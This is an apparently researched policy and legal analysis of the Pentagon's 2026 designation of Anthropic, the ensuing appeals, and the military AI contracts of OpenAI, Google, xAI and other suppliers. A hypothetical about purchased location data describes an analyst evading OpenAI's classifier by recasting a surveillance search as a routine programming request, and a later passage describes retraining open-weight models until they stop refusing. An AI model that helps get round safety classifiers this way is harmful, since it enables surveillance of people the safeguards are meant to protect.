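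On due process, the majority held that the government could act before hearing Anthropic because it needed to move quickly. Weeks earlier, on August 18, the D.C. Circuit had ruled for Hesai, a company the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Lin read that decision as requiring the government to give notice and disclose its unclassified evidence before acting, unless it can show a particular need for speed. Whether Anthropic's case was urgent enough is debatable. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which does not suggest an emergency, but it could reasonably answer that it wanted to stop contractors at once from building Claude into anything new.

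### Whether the majority's reading reaches every developer

The majority reads "manipulate" broadly. Every developer shapes its models in training, and any that teaches a model to decline certain requests denies the user some function. In the San Francisco case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other opaque models. OpenAI arguably fits the definition better than Anthropic, because it says it can update the classifiers that can block requests to its deployed model. Ordinary products could also qualify, such as a drone whose software keeps it away from airports, because that too denies the buyer a function.

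A usage policy alone fits the definition less well, because a contract clause cannot change how a model runs. Under the majority's reasoning, the policy seems to matter mainly as evidence of what a vendor might train into the next version of its model.

The definition therefore does little to limit the power, so the limits must come from other requirements. The secretary must determine that the risk is significant, and the record must contain some support for that determination. Here he relied on Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" term, its control over guardrails and weights, and its question about the Maduro operation. Of these grounds, only control over the models would apply to a developer on good terms with the Pentagon. The Constitution would still protect a company designated purely for its advocacy.

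These limits help a vendor least when the customer wants to do something the vendor forbids, which is the only time a restriction makes a difference. A vendor that gives way at that point never had much of a restriction, and one that refuses gives the secretary the first item he relied on against Anthropic. The ruling does not make every company with a usage policy a security risk, but it leaves any developer that keeps to its policy after the Pentagon has asked it to stop open to designation. Whether a designation follows would depend largely on the secretary.

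### Whether Lin's reading leaves the Pentagon enough room

The opposite objection to Lin is that a vendor can endanger soldiers without hiding anything. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter important technology is an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington.

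If a company hosted a model for the military and openly announced that it would cut off service during any operation it considered unjust, the policy would endanger the troops involved. But section 3252, as Lin reads it, would probably not apply, because the company would not be acting covertly.

The Pentagon could decline to buy from such a company, but this is harder when another contractor has already built the model into its product. Government lawyers raised this problem. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that ordinary contracting rules appear to deal with risky subcontractors. She cited a rule that generally stops contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has barred from federal work.

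This is one of the weaker parts of her ruling. The rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial items, and the commercial version of Claude may well be one. The rule also applies only after the government has suspended or barred the company, or formally proposed to bar it. The usual grounds for that are misconduct or poor performance, and insisting on a contract term is neither. The Pentagon could still write a ban on Claude into new contracts, but it would have to change existing ones individually.

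Under her reading, the Pentagon can still act against sabotage without waiting for an attack or proving that one is coming, so long as it can give a specific reason to suspect one. It also loses little in practice while the majority's reading of section 4713 stands, because that statute gives it a broader power over the same suppliers. If the full appeals court adopted Henderson's view, however, neither statute would cover a supplier that was open about its restrictions, and the Pentagon would have to rely on its contracts or ask Congress for broader authority.

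### What is barred now

The section 4713 designation remains in force. It restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Boeing could therefore use Claude on its airliners, as Michael said in March, but not on a Pentagon contract.

The measures Lin found unlawful were those that went beyond the Pentagon's own supply chain. Civilian agencies may use Claude, though none has to buy it. Military contractors may trade with Anthropic and use its models in work for other customers, despite Hegseth's post. This business probably matters more to Anthropic's finances than the Pentagon's does. The company had told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business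 customers had contacted it in alarm.

Lin's ruling changes little in practice for the Pentagon. The section 3252 designation can no longer exclude Anthropic from national security systems, but the section 4713 designation still covers Claude's use in the department's information systems.

### The appeals

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, which is close to Henderson's warning. The request was still pending in late November. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rehear very few cases,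 but the divided panel and newly interpreted statute make this one a stronger candidate than most.

Even if the judges agree to a rehearing, the designation will stay in force until they suspend it or rule against it. If they refuse, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on April 2. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal of her August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit, and the government normally has 60 days after a judgment is entered to file one. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that both the August and September rulings could face years of appeals. If the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's ruling on free speech and the September ruling survived, two appeals courts would have drawn different conclusions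 from much the same memorandum, and the Supreme Court would have more reason to step in.

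## OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On the evening of February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth ordered the designation of Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Talks had begun only two days earlier, according to the blogger thezvi in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, and Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". The paperwork may predate those talks, because The Intercept found a document signed by both sides on February 6 indicating that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract. OpenAI says the text the outlet received was only a draft.

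In a February 28 post, OpenAI listed three red lines. Its technology may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two roughly match Anthropic's. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It also said it opposed the designation of Anthropic and had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

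### The published clauses

OpenAI has published only excerpts. The main clause lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limits that follow refer to existing rules:

- **Weapons.** The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause cites the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys them.
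- **Other high-stakes decisions.** The system may not take over decisions that need a human's approval "under the same authorities".
- **Intelligence.** Any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and other listed authorities. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities".
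- **Policing.** The Pentagon may not use it for domestic law enforcement, except as the law allows.

These clauses are narrower than the red lines OpenAI announced alongside them. For instance, the red line on weapons has no exceptions, while the weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control.

On March 2, after several days of criticism, OpenAI published two additional sentences on surveillance; the weapons clause did not change. The first sentence, beginning "Consistent with applicable laws", forbids anyone to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

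OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would not use the service under this agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, named the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Any of them would need a separate contract modification to use the service.

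### What OpenAI controls itself

OpenAI says the model will run only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. It argues that this restriction alone rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. That is true of a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio. But a model on a distant server could still choose targets from video and send the coordinates to a weapon over a network. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because such a system would run in the cloud anyway.

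The cloud restriction also does not restrict targeting in which a person gives the final approval. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through Maven. The published OpenAI terms would allow the same use.

OpenAI runs the safety stack around the model and says it can update the classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also promises not to supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help military users, and safety researchers with clearances are "in the loop". OpenAI does not say whether those researchers read prompts, review flagged requests or only advise on improvements.

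If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has considerably more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov.

OpenAI does not expect the government to break the terms, but says it could terminate the agreement if that happened, as with "any contract". The comparison is doubtful. The February 27 document obtained by The Intercept amends OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal, which HigherGov lists as an other transaction agreement that now runs until June 2027. Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, explains that such agreements include termination rights and dispute procedures only if the parties have negotiated them. OpenAI has not published the clause that would show what it negotiated.

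### Where the wording is loose

The weapons clause depends on other rules, such as Pentagon policy. If that policy allowed a ship's defenses to fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, the model could direct those defenses without breaching the contract. This might be a sensible use, but readers of OpenAI's red line would not expect the contract to permit it. The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because a model that ranks targets for an officer who approves each one within seconds is arguably not acting independently.

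The surveillance wording has a similar weakness. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition", because the Pentagon could argue that the ban does not cover information about Americans that turns up as a by-product of another task. For example, an analyst might ask the model to map a foreign smuggling network from a large set of messages, and the model might profile every American who wrote to a suspect, even though the analyst did not set out to watch them. A definition of "domestic surveillance" could settle whether the ban covers such profiling, but the excerpts do not include one.

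The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the ban applies in addition to the law, or that it forbids only what the law already forbids. Tillipman leans toward the second reading, under which the clause would do little to prevent the surveillance Anthropic feared, much of which is legal.

The sentence on commercially acquired data is the best argument against her reading. Agencies may generally buy such data, so the sentence would add almost nothing if the ban merely repeated existing law, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. But the sentence states what the Pentagon "understands" rather than what it promises, so government lawyers could dispute that interpretation. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the think tank LawAI, still called the amendment a significant improvement where surveillance is concerned.

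### If the law or the policy changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that the Pentagon must keep to today's standards even if the rules change. When a user on X asked whether "applicable law" meant the law at the time of signing, Mulligan replied that OpenAI had intended this.

Howard and Versweyveld, the two founders of the legal company Virgil, argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) that the published excerpt of the agreement does not fix the law as it stood at signing. A contract that refers to lawful purposes normally follows the law as it changes. Parties who want to prevent this use a "freezing clause", found mainly in international investment agreements, and the excerpt has none. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), a case about savings banks whose contracts required them to obey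 "all applicable statutes". On their account, the Supreme Court read this phrase to include statutes passed later.

They also rely on a 1911 case that supports their argument less than they suggest. A railroad had promised a couple free travel for life, Congress then banned free passes, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could no longer enforce the promise. In that case the law became stricter, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that it will become looser. Nothing obvious prevents the Pentagon, as a customer, from promising to keep following a rule after its repeal. It had already accepted limits beyond what the law required under Anthropic's usage policy.

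It therefore matters whether the Pentagon made such a promise to OpenAI. OpenAI's best evidence is that the weapons clause cites the 2023 directive by date, and thezvi accepts that this might lock in that version. But the clause describes what the directive requires without clearly committing the Pentagon to follow it. Howard and Versweyveld add that the directive already allows autonomous weapons that perform as intended.

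Pentagon policy could also change much faster than a statute because, as Bullock points out, the department can rewrite it whenever it wants. If Hegseth dropped a requirement for human control, the weapons clause would immediately cover less, unless an unpublished part of the contract prevents this.

### A search through purchased location data

Suppose an Army office that protects bases buys phone location records for a city in Texas. After a week of protests outside a base, an analyst asks the model which phones were near the gate on at least three days, and where each phone was overnight. The records contain device numbers rather than names, but the overnight addresses would identify many of the owners.

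The purchase itself is probably legal, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026), so the office would have had a strong case under the February 27 terms. It could have cited "all lawful purposes" and argued that a search for a specific security purpose is not "unconstrained monitoring".

The March 2 wording makes the search much harder to defend, because it expressly mentions the use of commercially acquired information. The office could not easily claim that the clause excludes location records, since Fortune gave them as an example of what the new terms would cover. But the exclusion of intelligence agencies would not help OpenAI, because a base protection office is not an intelligence agency.

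Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, has described how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might interpret the clause. The lawyer would argue that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance, because FISA defines surveillance roughly as intercepting communications. The lawyer would also argue that a single question about who was in a certain place is not "tracking" or "monitoring", because those words suggest following someone over time. Carson does not say the Pentagon will read the clause this way. He thinks the clause goes beyond current law if carried out in good faith.

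His loophole does not fit the Texas search well. Following phones over several days from a protest to where their owners sleep is tracking in any ordinary sense. An analyst who asked only which phones were at the gate on one afternoon would have a better argument. The office could also say that it was looking for foreign agents and did not intend to surveil Americans.

OpenAI's classifier would screen the request before any lawyer reviewed it. It might detect that the coordinates are in Texas and block the search, even though it could not identify the phones' owners. The analyst could instead ask the model for a program that finds devices appearing repeatedly in one place, then run it on another computer. The classifier would then receive only a routine programming request. If OpenAI blocked all such requests, it would also block legitimate work, such as studying movements around a foreign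 port.

If the classifier blocked the search, the Pentagon might object that the contract allows all lawful purposes. Tillipman asks which provision would then prevail, and the answer is not in the excerpts. Hegseth's preference is fairly clear, since his January memorandum told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". If the classifier missed the search, one of OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice it, but secrecy rules could limit whom the engineer may tell.

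To terminate for breach, OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon had broken the terms, and government lawyers could respond with Carson's reading. OpenAI runs the service, so it could cut off access before the dispute was settled. But ending the whole agreement would also take the model away from users who had done nothing wrong, and OpenAI might owe damages if a court later ruled against it. The Pentagon had also just designated a competitor after a dispute over contract terms.

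By then the analyst would already have the addresses. Suspending one office's access would be more proportionate, and Microsoft did something similar when it disabled particular subscriptions used by Unit 8200. OpenAI has not said whether its contract permits it to suspend a single office.

### Amodei's memo and the objections from staff

Amodei wrote his internal memo about the deal within hours of the announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he sent the 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees and called the agreement "80% safety theater". According to TechRadar, he accused OpenAI of being more concerned with "placating employees" than with preventing misuse. He also doubted OpenAI's claims about a "safety layer" and objected to the "all lawful use" term. He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over a customer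 his company had just lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the leaked memo drew criticism even from people who had sympathized with Anthropic, and that Amodei apologized.

His charge describes the contract more accurately than the technology. The February 27 clauses added little to existing law, but filters that OpenAI can update might stop a forbidden request. Thezvi wrote in March that Claude Gov's classifiers could also refuse requests and that Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. Anthropic's later sworn account contradicts both claims, which supports OpenAI's statement that it has stronger technical safeguards. But nobody outside the classified deployment can judge how well OpenAI's safeguards work.

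Some OpenAI employees were unconvinced. Leo Gao wrote publicly that the contract excerpt was obviously "all lawful use" followed by text that is "not really operative except as window dressing". Carson agreed with him. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store.

OpenAI responded by changing the contract. Altman wrote that the company had been trying to calm the dispute but the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to the stronger surveillance language within days, which suggests that OpenAI could have obtained it by taking more time before signing.

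### Why the Pentagon accepted these terms

The Pentagon had just refused to write Anthropic's two bans into a contract, yet it accepted OpenAI's February 27 terms on the same two subjects. Tillipman notes that these terms defined the limits by reference to laws and policies that the government interprets, whereas Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce. OpenAI says the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so the department gave up little by agreeing. A State Department official wrote that the contract permitted "all lawful use", according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

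The March addition is more puzzling because it appears to forbid some lawful uses. According to thezvi, the Pentagon had insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of data about Americans in its last talks with Anthropic. Bullock said he was confused about why the Pentagon would accept OpenAI's language after attacking Anthropic for requesting something very similar.

The Pentagon may have read the new sentences as loosely as Carson's imaginary lawyer did. Michael's March 4 email to Amodei fits this explanation, since the wording he wanted, "in accordance with", is close to OpenAI's "consistent with applicable laws". Officials may also have objected to Anthropic more than to its terms, as Judge Lin's findings on retaliation suggest. The Pentagon also now needed a replacement for Claude, so OpenAI had more bargaining power than it would have had a month earlier.

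Tillipman also argues that OpenAI's structure removed the risk of a vendor disabling a model during an operation. That is hard to accept technically, because OpenAI runs the service and its filters and so could interrupt an operation much more easily than Anthropic could.

The Pentagon was apparently relying on OpenAI not to use that power. In *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, thezvi argued that mutual trust matters more here than the contract terms, though Altman claimed to be ready to withdraw if the Pentagon went too far. Altman encouraged that trust by telling employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon wanted the company's technical expertise but not its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

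Altman also told them he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the military wanted. OpenAI could therefore come under pressure to loosen its filters without any change to the contract.

### What has happened since

In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with OpenAI and other companies for "lawful operational use" of their tools on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it was unclear how the department would use them. By September, Michael was comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with Claude in Maven, so OpenAI's models had evidently reached military users there. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT for unclassified use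 on February 9, but the Pentagon did not add it to the list of approved tools until the end of August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

The use of ChatGPT in Maven complicates OpenAI's account of its controls, because Palantir supplies the Maven software. Tillipman points out that when the military uses a model through another company's platform, a separate agreement between that company and the model's developer may govern its use. It is not public whether OpenAI's classifiers check requests sent through Maven.

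The promise about intelligence agencies also covers less than it might seem. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that a separate $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command was active when OpenAI announced the exclusion on March 2. Cyber Command is not one of the agencies Mulligan named, although Paul Nakasone, now a member of OpenAI's board, used to lead both it and the National Security Agency. The contract's existence does not show that anyone used OpenAI's models for surveillance.

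No public record shows OpenAI's safety stack blocking a forbidden military request, or OpenAI finding a breach. OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the company's tools refuse uses that cross its red lines and that the signed agreement reflects those lines. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to relying on AI companies to report the risks of their own products. OpenAI could offer some evidence by publishing how many requests it blocks in each category, which need not reveal any operation. In November, Caroline Zier, a Pentagon veteran, was in charge of the company's limits on military use, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

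Most of the contract remains unpublished. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language in March, a spokeswoman sent only links to Altman's public statements. OpenAI has not released the clauses on termination, disputes or the exclusion of intelligence agencies. The government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 amendment, and The Intercept's reports on the released papers do not mention any document containing the March 2 wording. Whatever clause gives OpenAI "full discretion" over its safety stack is also unpublished. That clause might show whether the company may block a search that the Pentagon considers lawful.

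## What Google, xAI and other suppliers accepted

OpenAI has published some of its terms with the Pentagon, but Google and xAI, which also agreed in early 2026 to supply models for classified networks, have published none. The public knows about their agreements from leaks, unnamed officials, a Pentagon press release and employees who quit.

### Google's return to military work

Google's first big dispute over military AI concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage to help choose targets. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in 2018 and several resigned. Google's managers defended the contract at first, then decided not to renew it. The program continued without Google, and Palantir now supplies its main software, the Maven Smart System.

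Google then published AI principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The Intercept quotes the weapons pledge, which covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. Read strictly, the pledge ruled out building a weapon but perhaps not selling a general-purpose model such as Gemini to an army, since injuring people is not the model's main purpose. The principles were also a public statement, which Google could change on its own, and in February 2025 it removed the pledges from its website.

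Five months later Google won its prototype contract from the Pentagon, and in December 2025 Gemini went live on GenAI.mil. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reports 1.5 million daily users in June. That is probably the total number of people who had tried the platform, because the U.S. Department of War put the total at just over 1.3 million on May 1.

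The 2025 contracts also provided for a two-way exchange of information. The papers The Intercept obtained show that Google was to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and share data for testing models. A developer can learn what its customer wants and may gain some influence, but the exchange does not let it check or stop a particular use.

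Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reported. Such a review works when the customer asks for a specific product, but much less well for a general-purpose model on a classified network, because the customer chooses the projects after the sale.

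### The terms of Google's classified agreement

During Google's negotiations with the Pentagon, The Information's *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal as Company Rebuilds Military Ties* reported that Google had proposed limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human control, which were roughly Anthropic's red lines. On April 28, 2026, the same outlet reported that Google had signed a deal allowing the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose".

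The Information got the contract's wording from a single anonymous source, according to a Verge article excerpted on Slashdot, and The Jerusalem Post noted that Reuters could not verify it. But Google said it had signed the agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes*, and a spokesperson called it an amendment to the company's existing contract. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a separate source for the phrase "all lawful use". The leak is the main source for the remaining clauses, though Google does not appear to have denied them.

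| Subject | Reported contract wording | What Google or the Pentagon has published |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "any lawful government purpose" | "lawful operational use", in a Pentagon press release |
| Surveillance and weapons | The system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the US or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" | A statement that Google remains committed to a "consensus" against these uses |
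| Veto | Google has no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" | Nothing |
| Safety filters | Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters" when the government asks | Nothing |

The limits on surveillance and weapons are weak as reported. They use "should", which usually expresses a hope, rather than "shall", which contract lawyers normally use to create a duty. Experts told Nolan that the sentence puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The word "appropriate" adds little, because the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lets the department decide what is appropriate. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If they do, the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that an officer supervises.

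The sentence giving up a veto probably matters less than critics suggest. According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, they think it makes these limits largely symbolic. By its own account, Anthropic had offered the Pentagon nearly the same sentence while insisting on two firm bans. A company can give up any say over operations and still have a contract that forbids certain uses, but Google's contract apparently has no firm bans.

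Google conceded more in the clause on safety filters, which 9to5Google also quotes from The Information's report. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Nolan that Google, by contrast, would have to remove a technical safeguard that prevented the government from doing something lawful.

If the Army office that protects bases asked Gemini, rather than ChatGPT, to trace protesters' phones through purchased location data, a filter might block the request. The office could then ask for an adjustment, and Google would have to help if the Pentagon's lawyers considered the search lawful. The filter would still stop an analyst who acted on a whim and did not want to explain the request to a superior, but not a search the department had decided to carry out.

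The Pentagon also has good reasons to want such a clause. Filters designed for the public may block questions that military units need to ask, such as a chemical defense unit's questions about nerve agents. The clause may require less than Bullock's reading suggests, since a company that must "assist in adjusting" a filter might be able to propose a narrower change. The leak does not show whether Google can object, how quickly it must act, or whether it would have to retrain a model that refuses a request even without a filter. The clause suggests that the Pentagon needs Google's help to change the filters, which would give the company some practical leverage.

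Bullock also noted that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the company's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Both were comparing a leak about Google's agreement with excerpts that OpenAI chose to release. Bullock cautioned that other parts of OpenAI's contract may undermine its assurances.

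Little is known about how much Google can see of the military's use of its AI. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, told the BBC in October that the company "seems to have limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys its AI. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) carries a long extract from the interview. His wording is cautious, and nothing in the extract indicates he had read the contract.

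### The response of Google's employees

The day before the agreement became public, more than 560 Google employees published an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal, because the company had never clearly told them it was negotiating or had signed. Google's managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military but, according to the researcher, did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement in it.

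Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and that its limits were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". A Google director resigned in June, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Turner resigned in July, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*.

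Kirsch left in October, as did Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. Biddle (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori objected to the company's present contracts rather than to a speculative AI catastrophe. She told the BBC that her contract bars her from criticizing Google for life, so public objections may understate the discontent. Google replied that it reviews public sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its acceptable use policies and AI principles.

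None of this appears to have changed the agreement. A photograph in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (Will, 2026) shows Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, on stage with the head of Google Cloud at the company's conference for government customers on October 20, in the week Liguori resigned.

Google's employees had less leverage than in 2018, partly because layoffs had made them more afraid for their jobs. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had also learned from that dispute, and had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier for the company too. Google lost a contract when it dropped Maven, but by the time it signed in April 2026, the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms. Google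 sells cloud services to many companies that work for the Pentagon, so a designation could have cost it far more than the contract was worth.

### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before OpenAI or Google did. A defense official confirmed the agreement on February 23, 2026, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI agreed to "all lawful use" and did not respond to questions. There is no public sign that it asked for limits on surveillance or weapons, or kept control of any filters around the model.

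xAI's other bids suggest it was less reluctant than its competitors. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that xAI was the only frontier developer to bid fully in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI limited its part to turning spoken commands into digital instructions and did not take part in drone control or target selection.

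The Pentagon's later agreement is with SpaceX, xAI's new owner. On August 31 the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, where it is cleared for sensitive but unclassified information. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, names the supplier as Starshield AI, after SpaceX's brand for government customers. By September military users also had Grok in Maven. The government has not yet released xAI's classified agreement to The Intercept, so outsiders cannot tell whether the February terms stayed the same after the merger.

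### The eight agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks at impact levels 6 and 7. Its release names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Pentagon added Oracle to the release later that day.

The announced "agreements" were at different stages. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still finalizing details. OpenAI, Google and xAI had reached their deals earlier, so the announcement may have added little for them.

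The release describes the permitted uses as "lawful operational use", while Oracle (2026) wrote only "lawful use" in its announcement. The word "operational" could matter in a contract, but a press release is weak evidence of what the contracts contain. The Pentagon also wrote that American leadership depends on developers who "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which looks like a rebuke to Anthropic.

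In July Senator Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full text of all eight contracts by July 20. She wanted to know whether the terms were identical, and whether any company had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. She also asked seven of the companies to publish their contracts (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts*, 2026). No complete contract appears to have become public since.

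These companies give up different amounts of control when they accept an "any lawful use" term. Microsoft had enforced its standard terms seven months earlier to cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit. If its Pentagon contract overrides those terms, it has given up the right to do the same to the Pentagon, though as a host it may still be technically able to. NVIDIA gives up much less because, as a chip maker, it cannot see what its customers run. The Intercept cites an August report in The New York Times on fully autonomous drones whose software ran on NVIDIA chips.

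### Models whose weights anyone can download

DW describes Reflection, an NVIDIA-backed startup, as a maker of open-source AI, which for a language model usually means that the developer publishes the weights. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen the company when it had not yet publicly released a model. It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon now runs a Reflection model.

Meta had already shown how easily the rules for such a model can change. It originally prohibited military use of Llama, the family of models whose weights it publishes, but reversed this for US national security work in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Meta did not have to build anything or connect to any network to make the change. Even before then, an agency or a foreign army could have downloaded Llama and run it on its own machines, and only the license prohibited this.

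A license of this kind sets rules for use but comes with none of the other controls. If Meta had learned that a military unit was breaking the terms, it could have complained, declared that the unit had lost its permission to use the model, or sued, but it could not have cut off access, because the unit had no account to close and could copy the model file freely.

Anthropic could not recall Claude Gov either, but the Pentagon had to return to the company for new versions. A developer that publishes its weights cannot easily withhold the next version from one customer alone. It could stop publishing altogether, but that would deny new versions to all its users because of one user's conduct.

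With the weights and some computing power, the Pentagon or a contractor can also train the model further until it stops refusing. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) notes that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, and a conventional license may not give it that right.

Open weights therefore protect a military against the sudden withdrawal that Michael feared from Anthropic. They also give the customer more work, since it must find flaws, write its own filters and decide when to replace the model. If the weights are public, an adversary can practice attacks on an identical copy. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by training its copy privately, but many weaknesses would probably remain.

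### How willing suppliers changed the bargaining

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, only xAI had signed an agreement for classified work. Google and OpenAI had accepted "all lawful use" for unclassified systems, where, as Axios had reported days earlier, the term hardly matters. One person told Axios that OpenAI was "not close to getting a deal" for classified work because the issues were complex. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they had never raised concerns like Anthropic's, which was accurate, at most, about xAI and about unclassified work. Google later asked for contract language on the same two subjects as Anthropic, and OpenAI announced similar red lines.

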